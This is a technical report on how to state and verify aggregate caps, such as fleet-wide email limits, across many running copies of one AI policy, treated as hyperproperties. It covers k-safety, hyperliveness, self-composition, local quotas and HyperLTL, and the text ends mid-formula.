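# Limits on the combined effects of many copies of one AI policy, stated and checked as hyperproperties

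## Limits on one execution and limits on many

An AI developer usually trains one model and then runs many copies of it, one for each conversation, customer account or background task. Thousands of copies may be running in the same minute. Most safety rules for these systems apply to a single copy, such as a rule against sending customer data outside the company or a requirement to ask a person before paying an invoice. Other limits apply to what the copies do together. For example, too many messages will overload a mail server, whether they come from one sender or a thousand. An aggregate cap is an upper limit on a quantity combined over all running copies.

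A company might run 1,000 copies of an email-sending agent, each allowed to send up to 50 messages a day. If every copy sends 50, the total is 50,000, but the company's mail system can handle only 10,000 a day. An auditor who checked each copy's log separately would find no violation, because no copy exceeded its own limit.

Email providers already face this problem with human senders. For years Microsoft relied mostly on a daily limit per mailbox, which *Exchange Online to introduce External Recipient Rate Limit* (2024) gives as 10,000 recipients. *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025) announced an additional cap for each tenant, which is a customer organisation's whole account. Under this cap, an organisation with 1,000 email licences may write to 72,446 external recipients in 24 hours, whereas 1,000 mailboxes limited only individually could write to ten million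 recipients. Microsoft's rollout schedule, last updated in December 2025, shows that the cap was not yet being enforced for an organisation of that size, because enforcement was paused for tenants with more than 500 licences in the standard worldwide service.

An obvious fix is to cut each copy's allowance to 10 messages, so that 1,000 copies send at most 10,000. Such an allowance is a local quota, the part of the cap that one copy may use without consulting the others. Local quotas of 10 guarantee the cap only if at most 1,000 copies run. They also waste capacity, because a copy with 40 urgent messages must stop at 10 even when hundreds of others are idle. Avoiding that waste requires stating and checking the limit on the total itself.

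### Policies, instances and traces

A policy is the rule or trained model that determines how an AI system acts in each situation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a function that takes the sequence of past observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. All 1,000 email agents share one policy, but they behave differently because each has its own inbox and history, and because some of the policy's choices are random.

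An instance, or copy, is one running execution of a policy, with its own inputs and history. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) ties an instance to an initial user and a context window (the text available to the model). Under this definition, a chat session is one instance, and a user who asks the chatbot to regenerate a reply creates another. Counting copies therefore requires a convention, and a cap depends on which one the operator picks. Chan and colleagues treat instances as causally independent unless they interact or affect a shared entity in the world, such as one user's bank account. In the email example, the shared entity is the mail system, which the copies can overload without communicating with each other.

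Interaction can cause a further problem by changing how a model behaves. *Emergence World* (2026), which presents a platform for testing populations of agents over long periods, argues that a model may pass its safety tests alone and then behave unsafely among models from other vendors, so certification in isolation is "at best incomplete". In the email example, such certification is incomplete even though no copy's behaviour changes.

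A trace is the sequence of states or events in one execution. For an email agent, it could be a log of everything the agent read, wrote and sent. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, let every trace run forever, by repeating the last state of an execution that stops, and model a system as the set of all traces it could produce. A trace property is also a set of traces, namely those that meet some requirement. A system satisfies the property when every one of its traces belongs to that set. Written out, the email agent's daily allowance is

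Q = { t : for every day d, sent(t, d) ≤ 50 }

where sent(t, d) is the number of messages that trace t contains for day d. To decide whether a trace belongs to Q, one needs that trace and nothing else. Clarkson and Schneider's first example works the same way. Their rule is that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file, and a checker only has to look for a read followed by a write within the same trace.

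Most research on verifying AI agents also checks single executions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents built on language models. It defines a safety property as a formula of temporal logic, a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually", which the trace of one plan either satisfies or violates. Its main measure of enforcement, the safe success rate, is the fraction of tasks that an agent completes correctly with a plan that satisfies the property. If the property is the 50-message rule, the email company could score 100% on the day its mail system fails, because each plan is checked separately.

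### Hyperproperties

A hyperproperty is a requirement that a set of traces meets or fails as a whole. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term in a 2008 conference paper and define it as a set of sets of traces, in which each member is a system that the requirement allows. A system with trace set T satisfies a trace property P when T ⊆ P, so each trace passes or fails separately. It satisfies a hyperproperty H when T ∈ H, which can depend on how the traces compare with one another or on their combined effect. Every trace property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P.

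Clarkson and Schneider illustrate the difference with service level agreements, which set out how well a system must perform. An agreement that requires a mean response time below one second in each execution is a trace property. One that requires a mean below one second over all executions is a hyperproperty. Suppose 99 executions each answer one request in about half a second and another takes ten seconds. The slow execution breaks the first agreement, but the second holds because the mean over all hundred is about 0.6 seconds. Whether the ten-second delay is acceptable under the second agreement depends on the response times in the other executions. Clarkson and Schneider add that a system with infinitely many response times needs a special definition of the mean, and that for some such systems no mean exists.

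The email example is the opposite case because it concerns a total rather than a mean. If every execution stays below one second, the mean is also below one second. But a limit on the emails sent in each execution doesn't guarantee any limit on the total unless we know how many executions there are.

Moving from response times to caps requires care because Clarkson and Schneider's set T holds every execution the system could produce, including those that never happen. The email agent has infinitely many possible days, so adding up the messages in all of them would give a meaningless figure. The cap applies to the 1,000 executions that run side by side. A set also holds each member only once, so two copies with identical logs would count as one unless each state records which copy it belongs to.

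An operator can avoid both difficulties by keeping a single log of the whole deployment that records the state of every copy at each step. This log, called a joint run, is itself one trace. Over joint runs, "at most 10,000 messages a day" is a trace property again, but a limit on the mean over all possible days is still a hyperproperty. Whether hyperproperties are needed therefore depends partly on what counts as an execution. That choice also affects how a violation can be shown. Theorists distinguish k-safety, where at most k traces are enough to show any violation, from hyperliveness, where any finite set of unfinished traces can still be extended to a set that complies.

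### What a cap asks of a safety guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed-safe AI" for a family of approaches that aim at quantitative guarantees about an AI system's behaviour. Each approach has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes whether the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, ideally with a proof that others can audit. Their work is a position paper and a research programme. An aggregate cap places requirements on all three parts.

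Formally, the world model takes a state of the world and one action, and returns the possible next states and observations. For one email agent, the other 999 copies are part of the world, because their messages fill the same queue. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, so it must include those copies. This is awkward, since the model then contains 999 copies of the policy being examined.

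For people, whose behaviour is hard to predict, the same authors suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and checking the specification against each. Applied to the copies, this method is safe but too coarse. If the model only limits every other copy to between 0 and 50 messages, the proof has to allow for a total of 49,950 messages from them, so the 10,000 cap cannot be proved. A useful model has to describe how the copies' behaviour is correlated, for instance whether one news event prompts them all to write at once.

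The specification must state which copies it covers. Formally, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to one policy and one world model, with no separate input for the number of copies running. Dalrymple and colleagues list hyperproperties among the things a specification may contain, and their example of a managed compute centre includes legal caps on computation. But in that example a single AI system allocates resources for all the tenants, so one controller manages the total. With 1,000 separate agents, whoever writes the specification has to decide which ones count. Chan and colleagues describe an instance that runs an influence campaign by creating many descendant instances, each aimed at a different person. A cap on the copies started by the operator would not cover these descendants.

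Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, write the population into the limit directly. In their framework an organisation gets as much useful work as it can from its agents, subject to the condition

E[ Σ v ] ≤ B

where the sum runs over all tasks of all active agents, v is the probability that a task ends in a violation of the organisation's rules, and B is a risk budget. With B = 0.1, the organisation tolerates an expected 0.1 violating tasks completing at any moment across the whole fleet. The framework also includes a shared state for facts that no single agent's path contains, such as which agents have read which kinds of data. A running count of the messages that all copies have sent today would be a fact of that kind. The paper is conceptual, without experiments, and all three authors have an affiliation with the company Kyvvu. It shows how to write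 a fleet-wide limit and leaves open how well one would hold.

To check a limit on the total, the verifier must reason about many runs together. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read and check, and they hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Even a rigorous verifier doesn't examine the total if it checks each copy only against that copy's allowance. Checking combinations of copies can involve far more cases. Even if each copy had only two possible days, one with no messages and one with 50, the 1,000 copies would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 302 digits. But the total depends only on how many copies send messages, which leaves 1,001 cases. The total exceeds the cap in the cases where more than 200 copies send messages.

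### Three kinds of cap

The email cap limits a total over a period, and the period needs a definition. Microsoft counts recipients over a sliding window of 24 hours. A cap per calendar day would let the copies send 10,000 messages just before midnight and another 10,000 just after. The unit being counted also needs a definition. Under Microsoft's rule, 1,000 messages to the same external person count as 1,000 recipients.

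A cap may instead be a counting constraint, which limits a number at one moment, such as how many copies are connected to the mail server at the same time. Suppose the server accepts at most 200 connections at once. The daily cap doesn't prevent copies from exceeding that limit, because it allows 10,000 messages to be sent in the same second. The connection limit doesn't enforce the daily cap either, because 200 connections that each carried one message a second all day would deliver more than 17 million messages.

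The remaining kind limits an average, such as the mean number of messages per copy, or a population share, such as the fraction of copies writing to outsiders at a given time. The total that such a limit permits grows with the number of copies. A mean of 10 messages per copy permits 10,000 messages from 1,000 copies and 50,000 from 5,000. A limit on the average is therefore a poor way to protect a fixed capacity unless the number of copies is also fixed. This kind of limit suits cases where the proportion is what matters, such as keeping an untested update to a small part of the fleet.

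Real caps can mix these kinds. Microsoft's tenant limit is a total that grows more slowly than the number of licences, so it allows about 72 external recipients per licence at 1,000 licences and about 32 at 10,000. The risk budget of Kaptein and colleagues bounds the expected value of a sum, so a fleet could respect it and still have an occasional day with many violations.

### What evidence could support a cap

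A proof can cover every run that a model allows, and sometimes every population size. But the model may not match the real system. For example, a theorem about copies that act independently does not apply to copies that all react to the same outage. Computation gives an exact answer for one model, so an answer for 10 copies need not hold for 1,000. In model checking, an algorithm decides whether a finite model of a system meets a formal requirement. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023) surveys model-checking algorithms for requirements in HyperLTL, a temporal logic extended with "for every trace" and "for some trace".

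Sampling doesn't require a complete model. A tester runs the deployment many times and estimates how often the total passes 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the limits of such estimates with self-driving cars. A million safe miles suggest a failure rate below one in a million, but the estimate may no longer hold if human drivers start to behave more aggressively around the cars. Likewise, a thousand ordinary days of email are weak evidence of what will happen on the day when a product recall prompts every copy to write to its customers.

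Monitoring checks the actual run. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish a monitor that evaluates each action before it happens, and so can block it, from one that reads the logs afterwards and can only detect the violation. To stop message 10,001, a monitor must be able to block messages before they are sent and must keep a count across all the copies. Observing deployed systems can reveal what populations of agents do outside the laboratory, including forms of coordination that no modeller put into the model. But if the total stayed under 10,000 for a year, that would not show that anything had limited it, since the copies may have had little to send.

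## Which caps are hyperproperties

Caps differ in how many traces an auditor needs to prove a violation. If one trace always suffices, the auditor can check the copies' logs one at a time. For other caps, the auditor must examine several logs together, and for some, no finite collection of logs can prove a violation.

A requirement on sets of traces is equivalent to a trace property exactly when it can be checked one trace at a time, meaning that a set meets it if and only if each trace in the set would meet it alone. To prove this, let P be the set of traces t for which {t} meets the requirement. If the requirement can be checked one trace at a time, a set T meets it exactly when T ⊆ P, so it is equivalent to the trace property P. Conversely, a set T satisfies a trace property Q exactly when every trace in T belongs to Q, so any trace property can be checked one trace at a time.

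A cap fails the test if several traces can break it together when each would respect it alone, or if a set of traces can respect it when one of them would break it alone. A cap on mean response time fails in the second way, because many quick responses can offset a slow one.

### Hypersafety, k-safety and hyperliveness

Clarkson and Schneider classify hyperproperties by how a violation can be observed. They start from safety properties, which are trace properties that rule out some "bad thing". The bad thing must be finitely observable, meaning it appears in a finite beginning of the trace, and irremediable, meaning nothing later in the trace can undo it. For an email agent limited to 50 messages a day, the bad thing is a log that ends with the fifty-first message of the day.

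For a hyperproperty, the bad thing is a finite set M of finite traces. Write M ≤ T when every trace in M is the beginning of some trace in T. A hyperproperty H is hypersafety when

for every T ∉ H there is a finite set M of finite traces such that M ≤ T, and every T′ with M ≤ T′ is also outside H.

Anyone who holds the logs in M can therefore prove the violation. Neither continuing the logged executions nor adding new ones will restore compliance. If k traces are always enough to prove a violation, H is a k-safety hyperproperty. Ordinary safety is the case k = 1.

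A hyperproperty H is hyperliveness when every finite set M of finite traces has some extension T, with M ≤ T, that belongs to H. No finite set of logs can refute such a requirement, because the system might have further executions that make it meet the requirement. Clarkson and Schneider show that only the trivial requirement, which every system meets, is both hypersafety and hyperliveness. They also prove that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety hyperproperty and a hyperliveness hyperproperty, so a rule may combine a part that logs can refute with a part that they can't.

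By one of their theorems, if a set of traces satisfies a hypersafety requirement, so does every subset, because any bad thing in the subset would also be in the whole set. So a cap is not hypersafety if removing traces can break it.

Classifying caps takes this kind of argument because no general procedure exists. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) proves that checking whether a HyperLTL formula expresses a hypersafety property is Π¹₁-hard, and therefore highly undecidable.

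### Self-composition

k-safety matters in practice because ordinary verification methods can check it. The method is self-composition, which runs k copies of a system side by side as one larger system. For k = 2, the composed system is

S × S = { (t[0], t′[0]) (t[1], t′[1]) … : t ∈ S and t′ ∈ S }

where t[i] is the state of trace t at step i. Each state of the composed system is a pair of states of S, and its traces include every pairing of two traces of S, including each trace paired with itself. The k-fold version, Sᵏ, uses k-tuples instead of pairs.

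Clarkson and Schneider prove that for every k-safety hyperproperty H there is a safety property K such that a system S satisfies H exactly when Sᵏ satisfies K. To construct K, they take each bad set of at most k finite traces and line up its traces side by side to form one finite trace of k-tuples. K consists of all traces of k-tuples that do not begin with one of these finite traces.

If S violates H, it contains a bad set. Sᵏ contains every combination of k traces of S, so one of its runs begins with that bad set lined up, and Sᵏ violates K. Conversely, if a run of Sᵏ begins with a lined-up violation, its components are traces of S that form a bad set, so S violates H. Bueno and Clarkson have verified the theorem in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs.

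A verifier can then prove K with an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) describes the resulting method for k-safety as relatively complete. Roughly, a proof exists whenever the property holds, provided the verifier can establish the facts about the underlying data that the proof relies on. The method is hard to apply to many copies because the number of combined states grows exponentially. If one copy has 10 states, three copies have 1,000 combined states and 201 copies have 10²⁰¹.

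### Sums become local quotas

If copies act independently, checking a cap on a sum takes much less than self-composition with one component per copy. The following derivation is original to this report and uses only the definitions above.

Let T be the set of traces that one copy may follow, and let c(t) be the cost of trace t, such as the messages it contains for one day. N copies run at once, and each may follow any trace in T whatever the others do. The cap is

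for all t₁, …, t_N ∈ T: c(t₁) + … + c(t_N) ≤ B

where the same trace may appear more than once. This holds exactly when

for every t ∈ T: c(t) ≤ B/N.

If c(t) ≤ B/N for every trace t, then the total over any N traces is at most N × B/N = B. Conversely, suppose the cap holds, and let t be any trace. All N copies may follow t, so N × c(t) ≤ B, and therefore c(t) ≤ B/N.

The cap on the sum is thus a trace property, even though its formula involves N traces. It is also a 1-safety property when the cost can only grow over the course of a trace, like a count of sent messages. In the email example, B/N is 10, so a quota of 10 messages per copy is both sufficient and necessary. If one trace contains 11 messages, all 1,000 copies could follow it and send 11,000. Local quotas therefore unavoidably waste capacity as long as each copy can follow any trace independently.

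Rounding can leave more of the cap unused. With 3,000 copies, B/N is 3⅓, so each copy may send only three messages a day. The fleet can then send at most 9,000 of the 10,000 messages the cap allows.

The quotas can differ if the copies have different roles, but someone still has to set them in advance. If copy i can follow only traces from its own set Tᵢ, the largest possible total is the sum of the largest effect in each set, since the copies can all reach their maximum together. For example, an operator could let 100 customer-service copies send up to 50 messages each and 900 others send up to five each, for a maximum total of 9,500.

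The effect is more drastic for counting constraints. For example, the mail server allows at most 200 simultaneous connections, and 1,000 copies are running. At any moment, a trace has cost 1 if its copy is connected and cost 0 otherwise. The local quota is 200/1,000 = 0.2, so the only cost within it is 0. If all the copies may follow the same traces, the constraint holds only when no copy ever connects.

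A timetable avoids this result by giving the copies different trace sets. The operator could divide them into five groups of 200 and let each group connect only during its assigned minute. At most 200 copies can then be connected at once, and the copies don't need to communicate with each other. But each copy must know its group and follow a common clock, and if a group has nothing to send, its minute goes unused.

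Limits on an average over the running copies also reduce to quotas. If the mean effect of any N traces must be at most b, their total effect must be at most N × b, so each trace may have an effect of at most b. In this worst-case reading, limiting copies to a mean of 10 messages is as strict as limiting each copy to 10.

The reduction works because the effects are additive, every combination of traces is possible, and the cap applies to the worst choice of N traces rather than to an average over everything the policy might do. Caps that don't meet all three conditions can be genuine hyperproperties.

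### Caps on a union

Some limits apply to the distinct items that a system's executions reveal or reach in total, so repeating an item adds nothing. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. An execution may output a share, but the executions together must not output all k.

Suppose k is 3 and no execution outputs more than one share. Each execution is harmless alone, but three executions that output different shares reveal the secret. The requirement is therefore not a trace property. It is a 3-safety hyperproperty, because three finite traces are enough to show any violation and no later event can undo the release of a share. To check it, a verifier composes three copies of the system and proves that they never output three different shares between them.

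The proof for sums fails here because a thousand copies that follow the same trace all publish the same share. The worst case is a set of different traces, which a numerical limit on each copy doesn't capture. With a quota of one share per execution, the secret can still leak, while a quota of zero forbids harmless output. An operator could instead forbid every copy from outputting share 3. That rule is a trace property and protects the secret, but it is stricter than the requirement because it also excludes systems that output share 3 but never share 1.

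Other caps on distinct items work the same way. Suppose the email agents may write to at most 200 different outside addresses in total. If they exceed this limit, an auditor can pick 201 of the addresses and, for each one, a trace that contains it. The auditor needs at most 201 traces to prove the violation, and fewer if some traces contain several of the addresses. The cap is therefore 201-safety, however many addresses each copy writes to.

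*Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2012) proves a result of this form for information leaks. It considers deterministic programs with a secret input and a public output, and assumes that every value of the secret is equally likely. One of its measures, based on min-entropy, then equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outputs the program can produce. An upper limit of q bits on this measure is a (⌊2^q⌋ + 1)-safety property, where ⌊2^q⌋ is 2^q rounded down. With q = 3, the program may have eight outputs, and nine executions with nine different outputs prove a violation. The check runs nine copies on separate inputs and verifies that at least two outputs always match.

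The value of k grows with the cap. Under Yasuoka and Terauchi's result, checking a limit of 10 bits requires 1,025 copies in the composed program, and checking a limit of 20 bits requires more than a million. If q is an input to the problem instead of a fixed constant, the requirement is still hypersafety, but no single k covers every case. The same difficulty arises in a version of Clarkson and Schneider's secret-sharing example where the system must never output all the shares of a secret, however many there are. Exposing a secret split into 100 shares can take 100 traces, so no fixed k is enough. Clarkson and Schneider have no relatively complete method for verifying hypersafety when k is unbounded.

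### Averages

A limit on the mean over all executions has the opposite problem, because executions with small effects can offset those with large ones. Clarkson and Schneider classify their limit on mean response time as hyperliveness because, whatever delays an observer has recorded, the system might have another execution with enough quick responses to bring the mean below the limit.

The same argument applies to a cap on messages. Suppose the mean number of messages an email agent sends per day, taken over all its possible days with equal weight, must not exceed 10. An auditor who has seen only one day with 50 messages can't prove a violation, because four different possible days without any messages would bring the mean down to exactly 10.

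Removing traces can break the limit as well. Suppose the agent has exactly these five possible days, and an update rules out one of the idle ones. The mean rises to 50/4 = 12.5, although no remaining day is busier than before. Removing traces can't violate a hypersafety requirement that already holds, so this limit is not hypersafety and not k-safety for any k. An operator could therefore break a limit on an agent's average by making its behaviour more predictable, without adding any new behaviour.

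Yasuoka and Terauchi find the same contrast between counts and averages in information flow. Their example is a login program that prints one value if a guess matches the password and another if it doesn't. With four equally likely passwords, the program leaks 1 bit by the min-entropy measure, since it has two possible outputs, and about 0.81 bits by Shannon entropy, which averages over the outcomes. With eight passwords, the min-entropy leak is still 1 bit, but the Shannon leak falls to about 0.54 bits because the additional executions all print "no match". An upper limit on the Shannon measure is hyperliveness because further executions with an output already seen can always lower the measured leak.

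Once the population is fixed, adding traces can no longer bring an average back under its limit. If exactly 1,000 copies each contribute one trace, a mean of at most 10 messages is the same as a total of at most 10,000, and a total of 10,001 cannot be diluted. Yasuoka and Terauchi similarly observe that when a program has a limited number of possible inputs, the upper limits all become k-safety, with k equal to the number of inputs. They consider this k too large for a practical method except in very small cases.

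A requirement's class can depend on which systems one considers. Clarkson and Schneider show this for probabilistic noninterference, which requires public events to have the same probabilities whatever the secrets are. It is hypersafety if systems have finitely many states, but can be neither hypersafety nor hyperliveness if they have infinitely many.

An operator who wants to be able to prove a violation from logs can replace the average with a maximum. Clarkson and Schneider point out that a maximum response time in each execution is an ordinary safety property. However, a maximum is stricter, because it forbids the occasional slow response that the limit on the average was meant to allow.

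### Copies that share state

So far, each copy could follow any trace regardless of what the others did. Real deployments often coordinate their copies, for example through a shared counter that each copy checks before it sends a message. Only some combinations of traces can then occur as joint runs.

In a deployment of two copies, each may send one message or none, and the cap is one message in total. The copies share a token, and only the first to take it may send. Each copy has a trace in which it sends and another in which it doesn't, so pairing these traces freely gives four combinations. The token rules out the combination in which both send, so the cap holds in every joint run. The reduction to quotas gives each copy half a message, which means none. Since each copy can send one, the deployment wrongly appears to fail.

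Self-composition cannot model a token that two copies of a policy share. *Property Directed Self Composition* (2019) gives each of the k copies of a program its own variables, with none in common, which is right for comparing possible executions of one program. But if each copy of the policy had its own token, the composed system would include a run in which both copies hold a token and both send.

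Clarkson and Schneider note in their 2008 technical report that an observer can gather several traces by restarting one system repeatedly or by running several copies of it. The two procedures are interchangeable only if the copies don't affect one another. If the observer ran both email agents with the shared token, they would never both send, but restarting a single agent with a fresh token each time could produce two traces in which it sends.

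A check of single copies can also miss a violation that arises when copies interact. Suppose an email agent answers every message it receives. Tested alone with five customer messages, it sends five replies. If two copies write to each other, every reply prompts another, and both may continue until something stops them. This exchange doesn't appear in any trace from the single-copy test.

A more conservative model would let the inbox receive any sequence of messages, so that the traces of a single copy include the long exchange. Every joint run is then a combination of traces in the model, and a cap that holds for all combinations also holds for the deployment. But the model also includes many combinations that can't occur, such as a copy receiving a reply that no other copy sent.

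Checking the cap over joint runs avoids both errors, provided that each state also records whatever the copies share. If J is the set of joint runs that can occur, the email cap is J ⊆ C, where

C = { r : for every day d, sent₁(r, d) + … + sent_N(r, d) ≤ 10,000 }

and sentᵢ(r, d) is the number of messages that copy i sends on day d of joint run r. This trace property is also a safety property, because the log that ends with message 10,001 proves the violation. A verifier can use ordinary methods whether the copies coordinate or not, although the model has to include every copy and the shared counter.

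Whether a cap is a hyperproperty also depends on where a joint run begins and ends. Suppose the operator treats each day as a separate joint run, and the copies publish one share of a three-part secret on each of three days. Each run passes on its own, but the three together reveal the secret, so the requirement not to reveal it is 3-safety over these daily runs. If one joint run covers the whole deployment, the same requirement is a trace property.

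### Identical traces

Identical logs are still a problem for a verifier that works with a set of individual traces instead of joint runs. Suppose 999 copies follow the same trace, with cost 2, and the remaining copy follows a trace with cost 0. The set of their traces has only two members, so quantities calculated from it can be badly wrong.

| Quantity | Over the set of traces | Over the 1,000 copies |
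|---|---|---|
| Highest cost | 2 | 2 |
| Total cost | 2 | 1,998 |
| Mean cost | 1 | 1.998 |
| Share with non-zero cost | 50% | 99.9% |

A limit of 1.5 on the mean would hold for the set of traces but fail once each copy's trace is counted separately. Repeated traces do not change the highest cost, and they do not affect any cap on distinct items because they add no new address or share. Sums also still reduce to local quotas, because the reduction lets any number of the N copies follow the same trace. If it required N different traces, it would accept two copies whose only possible traces have costs of 10 and 0 under a cap of 10, even though both copies might follow the trace with cost 10, for a total of 20.

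Clarkson and Schneider's formula for mean response time has this problem even within a single trace, because it first puts all the response times into a set, which drops duplicates. If 99 responses take exactly half a second and one takes ten seconds, the set is {0.5, 10} and its mean is 5.25 seconds, while the true mean is about 0.6. The system would therefore fail their one-second limit even though it meets the intended agreement.

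Full logs of AI agents are rarely identical, since they contain timestamps and different conversations. Identical traces become common when a verifier simplifies the traces to make a model manageable. If the model records only how many messages a copy sends in a day, from 0 to 50, then 1,000 copies have at most 51 different traces.

Instance identifiers fix this by making the 999 identical traces distinct, so the mean over the set of 1,000 traces is 1.998. This works for the traces of one actual deployment, but it doesn't settle how to weight all the traces that a copy might have followed, because each still counts once for that copy, however unlikely it is.

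A multiset, a collection that allows repetition, has the identifiers built in. Kontinen, Sandström and Virtema (2023), in *Set Semantics for Asynchronous TeamLTL*, represent a multiset of traces as a set of pairs (i, t), where t is a trace and every pair has a different index i. They study team semantics, in which a temporal formula applies directly to a whole collection of traces. Multisets fix the number of parallel computations. Their alternative uses plain sets and leaves the number open, which loses accuracy but makes some problems easier to compute. For one simple logic they cite, model checking is P-complete with sets, so an efficient algorithm exists, but NP-complete with multisets, where nobody knows an efficient algorithm. A cap on a total or a mean can't use the easier set version, because it depends on how many copies follow each trace.

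A probability measure gives each trace a weight instead of a count of copies. If the trace of cost 2 has weight 0.999 and the trace of cost 0 has weight 0.001, the expected cost is again 1.998. Clarkson and Schneider acknowledge in the 2008 report that their formula for mean response time treats all traces as equally likely, and that other cases require a probability measure on sets of traces. *Temporal Team Semantics Revisited* (2021) describes multiset and probabilistic versions of team semantics as part of a recent shift towards quantitative questions.

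*Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) defines a logic whose formulas take an expected value, a maximum or a minimum over the traces of a probabilistic system, instead of using "for every trace" and "for some trace". In this style, a limit on the average cost of a trace is E π. c(π) ≤ 10, and a local quota is MAX π. c(π) ≤ 10, where c(π) is the cost of trace π.

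One of the paper's examples shows why the weights matter. An attacker has one guess at a user's password, and the formula computes each guess's expected success over users and takes the maximum. A plain set of passwords would list "123456" once, like any other, so it would not show that "123456" is a good guess because many people use it.

A probability distribution over one copy's traces doesn't describe how several copies behave together. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) uses a logic whose probability operator draws several random paths separately from a probabilistic model and evaluates a formula on all of them together. This suits copies that act independently, but it leaves out any common cause of their behavior.

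Suppose that each of 1,000 email agents sends 50 messages with probability 0.2 on a given day and otherwise sends none. The expected total is 10,000 whether or not the agents are independent. If they are independent, the total exceeds 12,000 on about one day in a thousand. If one news event prompts all of them at once, the total is 50,000 on one day in five and zero on the other days. Each agent's own traces have the same probabilities in both cases, so distinguishing the cases requires a measure on joint runs.

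## Formal languages for writing a cap

A program can check a cap only if it is written in a formal language. Most languages for hyperproperties come from computer security, where a typical requirement compares two or three executions, but a cap may concern a thousand copies. A small version of the email example shows where the languages differ. Suppose 20 copies share a mail server that accepts at most five connections at once.

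### HyperLTL

HyperLTL extends linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe a single trace. An LTL formula starts from basic facts that are true or false in each state, such as conn for "this copy is connected". It combines them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and with operators for time. □φ means that φ holds now and at every later step, ◇φ means that it holds now or at some later step, and ○φ means that it holds at the next step.

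HyperLTL adds quantifiers over traces. ∀π means "for every trace π in the set" and ∃π means "for some trace π in the set". Each fact carries the name of its trace, so conn(π) means that the copy is connected in trace π. Finkbeiner, Hahn and Torfah (2019), in *Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties*, give an example from security:

∀π. ∀π′. □(in(π) = in(π′)) → □(out(π) = out(π′))

Any two traces with the same visible inputs must have the same visible outputs.

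The direct way to write the connection limit is to name 20 traces and forbid any six of them from being connected together:

∀π₁ … ∀π₂₀. □ (no six of conn(π₁), …, conn(π₂₀) are true)

HyperLTL has no symbol for "at most five of", so a formula that sets this limit must rule out every combination of six copies separately, starting with ¬(conn(π₁) ∧ … ∧ conn(π₆)). Twenty copies have 38,760 such combinations. With 1,000 copies and a limit of 200, the formula must rule out every combination of 201 copies, and the number of those combinations has 217 digits.

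A shorter version counts the copies one by one. Let at(i, j) mean that at least j of the first i copies are connected. Then

at(i, j) = at(i−1, j) ∨ (conn(πᵢ) ∧ at(i−1, j−1))

and the limit is ¬at(20, 6). This takes 20 × 6 = 120 definitions, or 201,000 for the larger deployment. HyperLTL itself has no named definitions, so the saving depends on a tool that can store a subformula once and reuse it.

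The formula's meaning is a bigger problem than its length. Several variables can refer to the same trace. If a copy connects at noon in some trace t, all 20 variables can refer to t, and that one connection then counts as 20 simultaneous connections. The formula therefore holds only if no trace contains a connection, which is the same outright ban that the reduction to local quotas produced.

To allow connections, the formula needs a condition that the traces differ. Six variables are then enough, because they already range over every choice of six traces:

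∀π₁ … ∀π₆. (π₁, …, π₆ all differ) → □¬(conn(π₁) ∧ … ∧ conn(π₆))

HyperLTL can express "all differ" by requiring that some fact eventually differs between each pair of traces. With this condition, the formula forbids six different traces from having a connection at the same step.

The formula expresses the intended limit if the set of traces holds the logs of the 20 running copies, each with its own identifier. If the set instead holds every day that one copy could have, six possible days with a connection at noon violate the formula, even though a single copy can never hold six connections.

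If the set contains every possible day of every copy, the condition must instead require the six traces to have different identifiers. The formula then holds if, at each step, at most five copies have a possible trace with a connection. It can therefore verify a timetable that gives each copy its own minutes. Like self-composition, it wrongly rejects copies that coordinate through a shared counter.

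For copies that coordinate, the operator can write the limit over joint runs, which takes only one trace variable:

∀π. □¬at(20, 6)

where at(i, j) now refers to the copies recorded in π. This is an ordinary LTL requirement.

Two further restrictions matter for caps. A HyperLTL formula names a fixed number of traces, so the six-variable formula suits a limit of five but not a limit that grows with the population. If at most a quarter of the copies may connect, 20 copies require six variables and 1,000 copies require 251. LTL also has no numbers. A limit of two messages in a trace becomes

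¬◇(send ∧ ○◇(send ∧ ○◇send))

and a limit of 50 needs 51 nested occurrences of send.

The computation needed to check a cap depends on the number of quantifiers and whether they alternate. For m quantifiers of the same kind, the standard algorithm builds the m-fold self-composition of the system, so its running time grows exponentially with m, which increases with the limit the cap sets.

Alternating between ∀ and ∃ adds another exponential to the running time. Suppose an operator requires that, for every trace in which a copy fails, at least three different traces exist in which a copy could take over its work. This formula has ∀ followed by ∃. To handle the switch, the algorithm complements an automaton, which means building another that accepts exactly the traces the original rejects. The new automaton can be exponentially larger, and Finkbeiner and colleagues give a running time that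 is doubly exponential in the bound. Each additional switch requires another complementation. A simple cap needs only ∀ because it is an upper limit, while a minimum needs the ∀∃ form, which takes more computation to check.

### Counting distinct traces

Finkbeiner and colleagues avoid the long list of variables by adding a counting quantifier to HyperLTL. A requirement with an upper limit has the form

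∀π₁ … ∀πₖ. φ → (#σ : A. ψ ≤ n)

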